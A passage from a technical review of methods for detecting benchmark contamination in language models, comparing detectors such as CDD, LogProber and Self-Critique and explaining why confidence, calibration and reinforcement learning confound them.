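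This is an inference from the formula. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Sela measured both scores on the same problems as the number of exposures rose from a few to hundreds. Sela's successful runs may not have reached the stage where a model gives nearly the same answer every time. With full fine-tuning and ten copies of each GSM8K problem, average peakedness on the copied problems was only 0.34. If the typical problem had a peakedness near that value, the model was still giving other answers as well as the memorised one, and DVD might have flagged those problems too. If instead about a third of the problems had a peakedness near 1 and the rest near 0, the variance on each problem would have been low.

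The formula also does not explain why CDD failed on the rewritten problems. If recall meant repeating a fixed text, and the greedy answer followed that text, a 10 per cent chance of recall would give about five near-matches in 50 samples, far more than CDD needs. The likely explanation is that CDD measures peakedness, which depends on wording, while DVD measures how much the model's confidence in its least likely tokens changes between samples. A model that trained on a problem about "participants" has to adapt the solution when the test problem is about "students" or uses other numbers. It can confidently follow the remembered method every time and still write sentences that differ by more than five tokens.

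Of three rewritten problems that Liang and colleagues examined closely, CDD detected only the one about five real numbers, where the rewriting had changed little apart from the variable names and the two totals. Peakedness and variance can therefore both be low. If a model gave differently worded answers with steady confidence, both detectors would miss the contamination.

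## Confident from training on the problem, or confident from ability

Ability makes a model's answers agree, even on problems it has never seen. Suppose a solution takes five steps and a model gets each step right 80 per cent of the time. It will reach the correct answer in about 33 per cent of its attempts, and its mistakes will lead to a variety of wrong answers. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, about 95 per cent of its attempts will end in the same answer. Training on the problem could raise agreement by the same amount, so an auditor who sees only the agreement cannot tell whether ability or training caused it.

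### Agreement on the answer and agreement in wording

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used agreement among a model's answers to improve its accuracy. They sampled 40 worked solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. With PaLM, a large Google model, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. They reasoned that correct solutions may take different routes but must end at the same answer, while mistakes lead to different answers. A model's self-consistency on a problem is the share of samples that reach the most common answer. On GSM8K, this share correlated strongly with accuracy.

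Self-consistency ignores the wording of solutions, which is what CDD measures. In one example from the self-consistency paper, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the problem asks for the distance between the stops. One sampled solution subtracts 20 and 15 from 60. Another works out that the second stop was at mile 45 and then subtracts 20. Both reach the correct answer, 25, but their wording differs by far more than the five tokens that CDD allows. CDD would also have compared both with the greedy solution, which gave the wrong answer, 40.

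We would expect a model that can solve a problem to produce varied solutions that all reach the same answer, but a model trained on a reworded copy of the problem might do so too. When the model answers with a single letter, the wording cannot vary separately from the answer, so agreement in wording is the same as agreement in the answer.

### Why confidence should match accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70 per cent of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 are correct. A calibrated model's average confidence on a benchmark therefore equals its accuracy. If it solves 90 per cent of the problems, its average confidence is 0.90, even if it trained on none of them.

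An auditor could easily mistake a model's well-calibrated confidence for contamination. Suppose a calibrated model answers 100 new problems, 60 with confidence 0.95 and 40 with confidence 0.30. The auditor flags the 60 high-confidence answers and finds that 57 of them are correct, compared with only 12 of the other 40. Leaked answers to those 60 problems would produce the same pattern.

Many models are close to calibrated before post-training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on mathematics and factual questions. When models without post-training answered directly, nearly all were well calibrated, and small models did about as well as large ones.

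Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the training objective. A model that is 70 per cent confident on a group of questions but right on only 60 per cent of them would predict its training text better if it moved some probability away from its favourite answers. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would improve its predictions. They then assume, plausibly but without proof, that ordinary training finds such adjustments when they are easy to learn. For an adjustment to be easy to learn, the model must be able to predict its own spread of answers before it starts writing.

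A model usually cannot predict its answer to a long calculation in advance, and models were no longer well calibrated when they worked step by step. On GSM8K, models without post-training were underconfident when they worked this way. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it. Agreement between samples can therefore understate ability as well as overstate it.

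### Confidence when there is no answer to recall

GSM8K is old and widely copied, so some of the correlation between confidence and accuracy on it could come from memorisation. Better evidence comes from problems whose answers no model could have memorised.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimate its chance of settling each one. After they removed conjectures that were badly stated or already settled, 87 remained. The model was far too confident overall. Its average estimate was 0.617, but it settled only 9, or about 10 per cent. Even so, a conjecture it settled had a higher estimate than one it didn't about 71 per cent of the time. This figure is rough because there were only nine successes, some with closely related proofs. The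 conjectures had no published solutions to recall, so any link between confidence and success must have come from something else, most likely ability.

These were forecasts. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead measured confidence in finished answers, using 200 multiple-choice questions that they wrote by hand and kept private. One of the 50 mathematics questions asks for the third decimal digit of √867, multiplied by √456 and rounded. Nearly all of the 15 models tested had high accuracy and well-calibrated stated confidence on the mathematics questions. A detector that treated high confidence as a sign of contamination would have flagged many of these unpublished questions.

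*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reached a similar result with a different method. Its questions were based on actuarial tables that were probably in many models' training data. After excluding responses that showed signs of recalled figures, it found the same calibration patterns in the remaining 4,188 responses.

### Confident wrong answers

Confidence can also be high when a model has neither memorised the correct answer nor worked it out. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that students on a graduate course had drawn from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a school mathematics competition. Agreement between samples only weakly predicted whether the majority answer was correct, with rank correlations between 0.20 and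 0.59.

On 77 per cent of GPQA problems, the largest model gave the same answer in at least 80 per cent of its samples. That answer was wrong for 48 per cent of those problems. The mid-sized model was less consistent but was right slightly more often. A more confident model is therefore not necessarily more accurate, even though confidence and accuracy correlate across problems within each model.

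Some of this agreement came from a preference for certain letters. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the mid-sized model kept choosing the same content on only 35 per cent of them. Other errors may come from shared misconceptions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both got wrong, about twice as often as their general preferences for wrong letters would predict. On one question, all four models in this comparison chose D, although the published answer was B. A model that had memorised the published answer would presumably have chosen B, so something else made them agree, and the published answer may be wrong.

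Researchers disagree about which measure of confidence best predicts correctness. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 100 trivia questions. The models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with AUCs of 0.956 and 0.937, while agreement with three more samples scored only 0.765 and 0.790. (These AUCs measure how well correct answers are separated from incorrect ones, not members from non-members.) However, three samples give a very coarse measure of agreement. Ding used 50 samples and found that agreement predicted correctness slightly better than stated confidence on GPQA, though the difference was well within the margin of error.

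Stated confidence is nearly useless in some small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right. Token probabilities can mislead too. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), the average gap between token-based confidence and accuracy on a set of school science questions was 0.13 for Microsoft's Phi-2 and 0.38 for a DeepSeek reasoning model. The same confidence score can therefore correspond to different levels of accuracy in different models.

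### How post-training changes confidence

Much of the difference between models seems to come from post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same Mistral model. The original and a version fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a third version, also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was much less so. Training on these pairs rewards the preferred answer and does not directly penalise excess confidence.

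Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can have a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on the 2024 AIME. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, and its overconfidence grew. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning on example answers restored good calibration in a smaller Qwen3 model.

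Benchmarks also encourage confident guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a developer who trains for high scores has no reason to teach a model to decline to answer when it is unsure.

It is therefore risky to attribute a difference in two models' confidence to contamination, as Dong and colleagues tentatively did when CDD flagged more problems after instruction tuning.

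### When an answer detector finds correct answers instead

In *PaCoST*, Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024) found the same difficulty with min-k%. They fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions and applied min-k% to the answer alone. It flagged 86 per cent of the questions whose answers the model had trained on, but also 40 per cent of the questions whose answers it had not.

After fine-tuning, the model gave its chosen letter a probability of around 0.99999, whether or not that letter was correct. The correct letter therefore had a probability near 1 if the model chose it and near 0 otherwise, so a Min-k% flag on any one question in effect showed only that the model had answered it correctly. Training did make correct answers more common, though, so the difference between 86 and 40 per cent is still evidence of memorisation across the whole set.

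### LogProber: scoring the question

A model can be confident in an answer without having trained on the question. Asked "What is the next character in the sequence 17817817817817817?", many models are nearly certain the answer is 8, because continuing a repeated pattern is easy for them. They are very unlikely to have trained on this exact question. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) use this example in *LogProber* to argue that an auditor should look at the probability the model assigns to the question instead of the answer, since a model that can solve a new problem will still find it hard to predict the problem's wording.

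Their method, LogProber, assumes that once a model has read enough of a memorised question to recognise it, the remaining tokens will have probabilities close to 1. The auditor:

1. feeds the question to the model and records the surprise of each token, which is −log p;
2. sorts these values from smallest to largest;
3. keeps a running total as each value is added;
4. adds up all the running totals and divides by the number of tokens, which gives the area under the curve;
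5. takes the logarithm of the area, called the Safe Score, and flags the question if the score is below 1.

Two invented five-token questions show the calculation.

| | Memorised question | New question |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise values, sorted | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 2.0 | 1.0, 1.5, 1.5, 2.0, 2.0 |
| Running totals | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 2.4 | 1.0, 2.5, 4.0, 6.0, 8.0 |
| Area | 0.68 | 4.30 |
| Safe Score | −0.39 | 1.46 |

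These steps follow the method's description and diagram. The printed pseudocode seems to sort the tokens in the opposite order and leaves out the sum of the running totals. With the smallest values first, the most surprising token enters only the last running total, while the least surprising enters all of them. One changed number in a memorised question should therefore affect LogProber much less than min-k%, which concentrates on the most surprising tokens.

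The score also depends on the question's length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, LogProber flags a 20-token question, which scores 0.10, but does not flag a 100-token question, which scores 1.67, even though both have the same perplexity. Yax and colleagues chose the threshold of 1 because it worked in almost all their experiments, but it may be too strict for benchmarks with long questions.

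### Old and new versions of a psychology test

The first experiment used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short psychology test whose questions tempt people into a quick wrong answer. The best-known question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1.00 more than the ball. The answer is 5 pence, but many people say 10. These questions have appeared in books, papers and forums for years, so the training data of most language models probably contains many copies of them.

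Yax and colleagues compared seven old items with seven new versions written for research on language models. In the new version of the bat-and-ball problem, a scarf costs €210 more than a hat, and together they cost €220. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model, which Meta had trained before the new items appeared. The average Safe Score clearly separated the old items (−0.40) from the new ones (2.64).

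This is an easy case, because few benchmark problems are as famous as the bat and the ball. The new items are reworded copies of the old ones, with the same solutions but different settings and numbers. If Llama had trained on the old items, the new ones were contaminated in the sense used in this report, yet LogProber classed them as clean. Yax and colleagues do not discuss this weakness in connection with this test, but they acknowledge that they never tested LogProber on training with closely related questions.

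### Training on the question, the answer, both or neither

The old and new items could differ in more than familiarity, so Yax and colleagues next trained Llama on the new ones. They fine-tuned all its weights on 52,000 general instructions, adding ten copies of each new item in three of the four conditions. Training made three passes through the data, so each new item appeared 30 times in those conditions. The conditions differed in which tokens the model learned to predict.

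| What the model learned to predict | Accuracy on the new items | Safe Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither question nor answer | Middling | 2.98, so not flagged |
| Question and answer | Very high | −0.83, so flagged |
| Question only | No improvement | Low, so flagged |
| Answer only, with the question as context | High | High, so not flagged |

The first two rows use the same items and starting model, so they confirm that training lowered the score. The other two show that a low question score and an inflated test score can each occur without the other. A model can memorise the wording of a question without getting better at answering it, or memorise the answers while still assigning low probability to the questions.

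Yax and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not detect training on answers alone, which is common in fine-tuning. Zhang, Lin and Wan found the same problem with another score, min-k%. When they applied it to the whole item instead of just the answer, it flagged only 2 per cent of the questions whose answers the model had trained on.

### The comparison with CDD

Yax and colleagues then compared LogProber with CDD on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on 10,000 ordinary examples and 100 copies of each of 100 test items, called split A. They kept another 100 test items, split B, out of the training data. They also trained a control model on only the ordinary examples. The paper gives the Qwen model's size as 32 billion parameters in the main text but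 7 billion in several captions and a heading.

This was an enormous dose. Copies of the 100 test items made up half the training examples, and with five passes over the data, the model saw each item 500 times. These are the accuracies for telling split A from split B at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights:

| Learning rate | LogProber, MMLU | CDD, MMLU | LogProber, BigCodeBench | CDD, BigCodeBench |
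|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 0.00005 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 0.000005 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

On MMLU, CDD flagged essentially every question in both splits, even for the control model. The length of the answers is enough to explain this, though Yax and colleagues attribute it to confidence, since Qwen2.5 is good at MMLU. They cut each answer to one character, so a sample matches the greedy answer whenever it has the same letter, and CDD needs only one match in 50 samples. If a model knew nothing and guessed among four letters, each sample would still have at least a 25 per cent chance of matching. The chance that none of the 50 matched would be less than one in a million, so CDD would flag essentially every question.

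The MMLU result therefore shows that CDD, with its default settings, cannot work on single-letter answers, but not that it flags ability as memorisation. BigCodeBench is a fairer test because the model could write up to 100 tokens. On it, CDD detected at least 93 per cent of the items in split A at every learning rate, and its errors were mostly false alarms. The reported figures imply that it flagged about 46 per cent of split B at the lowest learning rate, 57 per cent at the middle rate and 69 per cent at the highest. Stronger fine-tuning seems to have made the model's answers more uniform even on problems it had not trained on, which supports the suspicion that CDD partly detects fine-tuning in general.

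LogProber's advantage disappeared at the lowest learning rate. It detected 13 per cent of the contaminated MMLU questions and 1 per cent of the contaminated programming tasks, though it still raised no false alarms. Yax and colleagues suggest that the opening words of a question are hard to predict without context, while the model has the whole question as context when it writes the answer. If so, an answer could show traces of light training before the question does. The fixed threshold may also have been too strict, especially for long programming tasks.

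The weak result also undermines Yax and colleagues' assumption that Qwen2.5 probably did not see the MMLU test questions in pre-training. They base this on LogProber flagging none of the questions in the control model, but LogProber also missed most of the questions that another model had certainly seen 500 times at a low learning rate. Qwen2.5 came out years after MMLU, so it may have trained on the questions before the experiment began.

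LogProber was compared only with CDD, so it is unclear whether its sorting and summing improve on the plain perplexity of the question. In Sela's experiments, question perplexity also separated heavily repeated problems from unseen ones almost perfectly. LogProber's success may therefore come more from scoring the question than from its formula.

### Combining question and answer evidence

Since the two kinds of test fail in different ways, Yax and colleagues suggest using both. They interpret the possible outcomes as follows:

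| Question test | Answer test | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | The model trained on the question and answer, or on the question alone and is confident for another reason |
| Positive | Negative | The model trained on the question alone |
| Negative | Positive | The model trained on the answer alone, or is simply confident |
| Negative | Negative | The model did not train on the item |

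The results in the third row don't show whether a model's confidence comes from training on the problem or from ability. A capable model given an easy new problem can produce the same pair of results as a model fine-tuned on the answer. This may be the most common outcome for strong models on easy benchmarks.

The conclusion in the last row is too strong. In Sela's experiments, CDD failed to detect training after a single exposure to each problem, and LogProber failed to detect it at a low learning rate, even after hundreds of exposures. Both tests could also miss training on reworded copies. Two negative results make heavy training on the exact question and answer unlikely, but they do not show that the model never trained on the problem.

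## Reinforcement learning makes answers uniform on unseen problems too

Most reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are further trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The model never sees a worked solution during this stage. Including a test problem can still inflate the test score, but it leaves different traces. The same training also changes the model's answers to problems it has never seen.

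### Why likelihood scores weaken

Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning (fine-tuning on example answers) raise the probability of a fixed text. If that text is the published solution to a test problem, perplexity and min-k% measure the effect directly. Reinforcement learning has no fixed text. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, set out how a widely used algorithm called GRPO works. For each question it samples a group of answers from the model, gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and computes

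advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in answers with a negative one. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. This update does not use the published solution. The published solution's probability may rise if the model's own correct answers resemble it, or fall if the model converges on another method.

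If all 16 answers are correct, every advantage is zero. A model that already answers 7 every time to the MATH-500 problem about perfect powers therefore gets almost no training signal from it, so training on that problem leaves almost nothing for an auditor to detect.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on some of the MATH test problems for 60 passes and held out other problems from the same test set as non-members. Accuracy became higher on the training problems than on the held-out ones, so the training inflated scores. But on the reference answers, the AUCs were only 0.56 to 0.58 for average loss, 0.53 to 0.54 for the zlib ratio and 0.52 to 0.55 for min-k%. On the models' own answers, all three had AUCs no higher than 0.59. Perplexity detected repeated problems much better in Sela's fine-tuning experiments, which used smaller models.

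Further training can also weaken the traces of contamination from an earlier stage, as Bordt and colleagues found for accuracy.

### How entropy falls

The entropy of the next token is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.90, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. Researchers usually track the average over all the tokens in a model's answers, and in reinforcement learning this average tends to fall steeply.

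Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same 17,000 or so mathematics problems under many settings. These are some of the results, with accuracy averaged over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Setting | Entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | about 0.37 | 20.4% |
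| One update per batch of answers | 0.118 | 44.1% |
| Four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Four updates per batch, with a looser cap | 0.539 | 44.0% |

The cap in the last row limits how far the updates can raise a token's probability above its value when the model wrote the answer. By default, GRPO stops raising the probability once it has risen by 20 per cent. Raising the cap to 28 per cent made the final entropy 30 times higher, with almost the same accuracy. Both models had trained on the same problems, so an auditor who took low entropy as a sign of contamination would suspect only the model trained with the 20 per cent cap.

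The choice of training problems also affects entropy. With one update per batch, training on a random subset of 616 problems produced an entropy of 0.029, compared with 0.118 for the full set.

Jin and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy to successful answers, which consist mostly of tokens that were already probable. Rewarding these answers makes those tokens even more probable. When the researchers trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages, entropy rose to 0.88. *UloRL* (2025) attributes the fall more narrowly to the tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high probability. Leaving those tokens out of training raised entropy in all three models tested. According to *STARE* (2026), sampling at a higher temperature during training only delays the fall.

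Average entropy is hard to interpret even within one model. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that the average mixes successful attempts with failed ones and reasoning with formatting, and that it depends on answer length.

### Seen and unseen problems compared

Entropy also falls on problems outside the training set, so an auditor cannot conclude from a fall alone that the model was trained on a problem. Jin and colleagues used AIME 2024 only for testing, yet the answers to its problems became less varied as the model's entropy fell. The entropy of the questions also fell, and it fell more for AIME than for a set of non-mathematical instructions. An auditor who compared those two sets could therefore mistake a difference in subject for contamination.

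In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared seen and unseen problems directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a set of mathematics problems for 200 steps, or about six passes. At intervals they sampled answers and counted the three-word fragments of mathematical working that appeared in at least half of the answers to a problem.

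| Training step | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments, seen problems | 856 | 2,240 | 3,817 | 4,673 |
| Fragments, unseen problems | 840 | 1,684 | 2,639 | 3,476 |

Between steps 50 and 200, the count of repeated fragments rose by 3,817 on seen problems and by 2,636, or about 69 per cent as much, on unseen ones, which the model had not practised. Some of the increase may reflect longer answers, which contain more fragments. Unseen problems at step 150 also had more repeated fragments than seen problems at step 100, so an auditor who doesn't know how long training lasted cannot set a threshold in advance.

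The groups still differed. By another measure, the answers fell into at most two distinct patterns of reasoning for 45 per cent of seen problems but only 22 per cent of unseen ones. A detector has to separate that difference from the general loss of variety.

### RL-MIA and Self-Critique

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They first considered using entropy directly, but rejected it because entropy also collapsed on clean problems. Liu and colleagues' experiments support that decision, since the entropy of the trained models' own answers separated members from non-members with AUCs of only 0.53 to 0.65.

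To test alternatives, Tao and colleagues built a benchmark called RL-MIA. They added half of the AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 problems to about 46,000 other mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, and left the other half out for comparison. They also used two kinds of computer-generated logic puzzle. In Knights and Knaves, the solver works out who always lies and who always tells the truth. In the SAT puzzles, the solver finds true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. A separate experiment used GSM8K.

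The last column below gives the standard error of the AUC for a detector that guesses at random, which is √((m + n + 1) / 12mn) for m members and n non-members.

| Test set | Members | Non-members | Occurrences of each member | Standard error under chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15 | 15 | 2 | 0.11 |
| AIME 2025 | 15 | 15 | 2 | 0.11 |
| Knights and Knaves | 50 | 50 | 3 | 0.06 |
| SAT | 50 | 50 | 3 | 0.06 |
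| GSM8K | 659 | 660 | 4 | 0.02 |

Their detector, Self-Critique, rests on the idea that a model which has practised a problem will find it hard to leave the solution that earned rewards. The auditor:

1. gets the model's greedy answer and records the entropy at each token;
2. shows the model the problem and that answer, and asks for a solution that takes a different path;
3. records the entropy at each token of the second greedy answer;
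4. adds zeros to the shorter sequence until both have the same length, and computes their cosine similarity (the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two sequences' lengths as vectors);
5. multiplies the result by the ratio of the shorter answer's token count to the longer one's.

A high score counts as evidence of contamination. Estimating the entropies from just the three most likely tokens at each step lowered the AUC on AIME 2025 only slightly, from about 0.72 to 0.70.

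The score compares the answers position by position, so shifting one answer by a single token can lower it sharply. In an invented example, the first answer has four tokens with entropies 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6. A second answer with entropies 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5 scores almost 1. But if the second answer repeats the first exactly after one extra opening token with entropy 0.1, the peaks no longer line up and the score drops to 0.17. A model that reproduced a memorised solution after a few new introductory words could therefore appear not to have memorised it.

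A model can also get a high score without having memorised the problem. For example, there are few ways to solve the problem about perfect powers without counting the divisors of 24, so a model asked for a second solution is likely to count them again.

### The original results

Tao and colleagues applied the older likelihood scores to the models' answers instead of the questions. They also built two entropy-based methods for comparison. Entropy-Temp compares the entropies of randomly sampled answers, and Entropy-Noise puts unrelated text in front of the problem. Each cell gives the AUC for Qwen2.5-7B, then for DeepSeek-Math-7B.

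| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Knights and Knaves | SAT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 / 0.53 | 0.56 / 0.41 | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.50 / 0.64 | 0.51 / 0.53 |
| Min-k% | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.35 | 0.49 / 0.42 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.58 / 0.53 | 0.45 / 0.56 | 0.40 / 0.47 | 0.31 / 0.49 | 0.44 / 0.51 |
| ReCaLL | 0.61 / 0.46 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.59 / 0.54 |
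| CDD | 0.57 / 0.49 | 0.52 / 0.51 | 0.47 / 0.48 | 0.47 / 0.50 | 0.51 / 0.50 |
| Entropy-Temp | 0.64 / 0.48 | 0.42 / 0.54 | 0.49 / 0.43 | 0.69 / 0.61 | 0.56 / 0.52 |
| Entropy-Noise | 0.57 / 0.56 | 0.63 / 0.69 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.62 / 0.55 |
| Self-Critique | 0.72 / 0.67 | 0.72 / 0.61 | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.70 / 0.64 |

Self-Critique had the highest average for both models. This is unlikely to be luck, because the average AUC of four detectors guessing at random on these sets would have a standard error of only about 0.04. The AIME results alone are much weaker evidence, since an AUC of 0.72 is two standard errors above chance and 0.61 is only one.

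The ranking of the methods is also uncertain. On SAT with the Qwen model, Entropy-Noise beat Self-Critique, but their 95 per cent intervals, 0.67 to 0.86 and 0.56 to 0.76, overlap. Min-K%++ scored 0.31 on the same puzzles, more than three standard errors below chance. One such score among 64 might be an accident, or the members and non-members might have differed before training. Shi, Xiang and colleagues note that RL-MIA doesn't explicitly control for such differences. Running the detectors on the models before reinforcement learning would be a good way to check for them.

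GSM8K, by far the largest set, gave one of the weakest results, with Self-Critique reaching an AUC of 0.59 on a Qwen2.5 model of only half a billion parameters. Tao and colleagues suspected that the model had already seen many of the problems in pre-training, so they used a perplexity-based score to select the tenth with the fewest signs of earlier exposure. The AUC was 0.88 on these problems, compared with 0.54 on a random tenth. Earlier exposure may therefore hide the traces of reinforcement learning. But the selected problems may also have been harder, which would have left more for the training to change.

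### Two re-tests

Zhang, Yue and colleagues followed the RL-MIA set-up, training the same two models on the same two kinds of puzzle. Self-Critique did little better than chance on one kind and no better than chance on the other.

| Model and puzzle | AUC in the original | AUC in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Knights and Knaves | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek, Knights and Knaves | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Qwen, SAT | 0.67 | 0.49 |
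| DeepSeek, SAT | 0.67 | 0.43 |

Self-Critique also scored between 0.48 and 0.58 on four publicly released reasoning models, which brought its average over all eight models to 0.51. Zhang, Yue and colleagues were promoting a rival detector, so they had little reason to make Self-Critique perform as well as it could. They did report an AUC of 0.75 for it on the mathematics problems used to train another released model, but the non-members in that test came from a different and probably harder source.

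The other re-test, OLMo-Detect, measured an average AUC of 0.47 for Self-Critique. Its design differs more from the original, since half of that average comes from conversations used in preference training, which has no checkable answers. This difference alone does not explain the failure well, because Tao and colleagues had reported AUCs of 0.62 to 0.70 for four kinds of preference training.

The other half comes from GSM8K and MATH problems preceded by worked examples, eight for GSM8K and three for MATH, as in OLMo 2's own training. The examples steer the model towards one style of solution on both seen and unseen problems. The models had also trained on the GSM8K members, with solutions, before reinforcement learning began, and the 0.59 on GSM8K suggests that Self-Critique works poorly in that situation. This half used 261 members and 261 non-members, so the weak result is not due to a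 small sample.

These differences could explain why the OLMo-Detect results differ from the original ones, but they do not explain the failure on the logic puzzles. Until someone explains that failure, a Self-Critique score is weak evidence about any particular problem.

### Detectors that still find something

The rival detector, Min-kNN Distance, needs only the text of the answers. The auditor samples 32 answers and measures the edit distance from each to its nearest neighbour, divided by the length of the longer answer. The score is the average of the ten smallest distances, and a low score suggests that the model was trained on the problem. On the four puzzle models, Min-kNN Distance had AUCs of 0.57 to 0.80, compared with 0.46 to 0.50 for CDD. CDD probably did worse because it looks for near-copies of a single greedy answer, whereas reinforcement learning tends to leave a few recurring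 patterns of reasoning whose wording still varies.

Min-kNN Distance had AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76 on the four released models, but this is weaker evidence because the members came from the models' training sets and the non-members mostly from hard competitions such as AIME. Harder problems probably produce more varied answers whether or not the model has trained on them. The AUC hardly changed when the questions were reworded (0.71 instead of 0.72), but the same would be true if the detector were only separating training-set problems from competition problems.

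An auditor who also has the model from before reinforcement learning can measure how much each problem's answers changed, so the general loss of variety matters less. Liu and colleagues combined the change in accuracy with the change in token probabilities, using a classifier trained on known members and non-members. Its AUCs were 0.71 to 0.84, but only 0.49 to 0.55 on problems that the model had answered correctly every time both before and after training. This is expected, since the advantages for those problems were zero. For the larger model, more than a third of the problems were in this group. Most of the false alarms came from easy unseen problems that the model had already solved fairly often and solved even more reliably after training on other problems.

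## Tests that compare a problem with a matched counterpart

Outside auditors rarely have an earlier version of a model to compare with the current one, so they have to compare problems instead. They test whether the model is more confident, consistent or accurate on a published problem than on an equivalent one it cannot have seen.

Let a be the score that the model would get on the published problem without having trained on it, and let m be the amount that training on it added. For the counterpart, let a′ be the score without that training and m′ the amount that the same training added. Then

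difference in scores = (a − a′) + (m − m′).

The difference between a model's scores on a published problem and on its counterpart measures memorisation if the two problems are equally hard and equally natural, and if training on the published problem did not improve the score on the counterpart. An awkwardly worded counterpart lowers the model's score on it, which can make a clean model look contaminated. If the counterpart is too close to the original, memorisation raises both scores by nearly the same amount, so a contaminated model looks clean.

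The invented figures below give the confidence of two models on four published problems and their counterparts.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, published | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.935 |
| Model A, counterpart | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.935 |
| Model A, difference | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Model B, published | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
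| Model B, counterpart | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Model B, difference | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Ability is enough to explain model A's high confidence, because model A is just as confident on problems it cannot have seen. Model B is less confident overall, but its confidence drops on every problem when the auditor switches to the counterpart. An auditor who looked only at raw confidence would suspect model A instead. A paired t-test measures how consistent model B's drop is by dividing the mean difference by its standard error: 0.13 / (0.0316 / √4) = 8.2. With four pairs, chance alone would produce a value this high about 0.2 per cent of the time.

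The zero for model A does not prove that the model never trained on the problems. If its confidence would have been about 0.93 without that training, the training could have raised it only slightly.

### PaCoST: reworded questions

Zhang, Lin and Wan built PaCoST (Paired Confidence Significance Testing) on this kind of comparison, using reworded questions as the counterparts. The auditor:

1. has a language model, by default Llama 2-7B, reword each question without changing its meaning or its numbers;
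2. gets the audited model's answer to both versions;
3. shows the audited model each question with its own answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and records the probability of "Yes" as its confidence;
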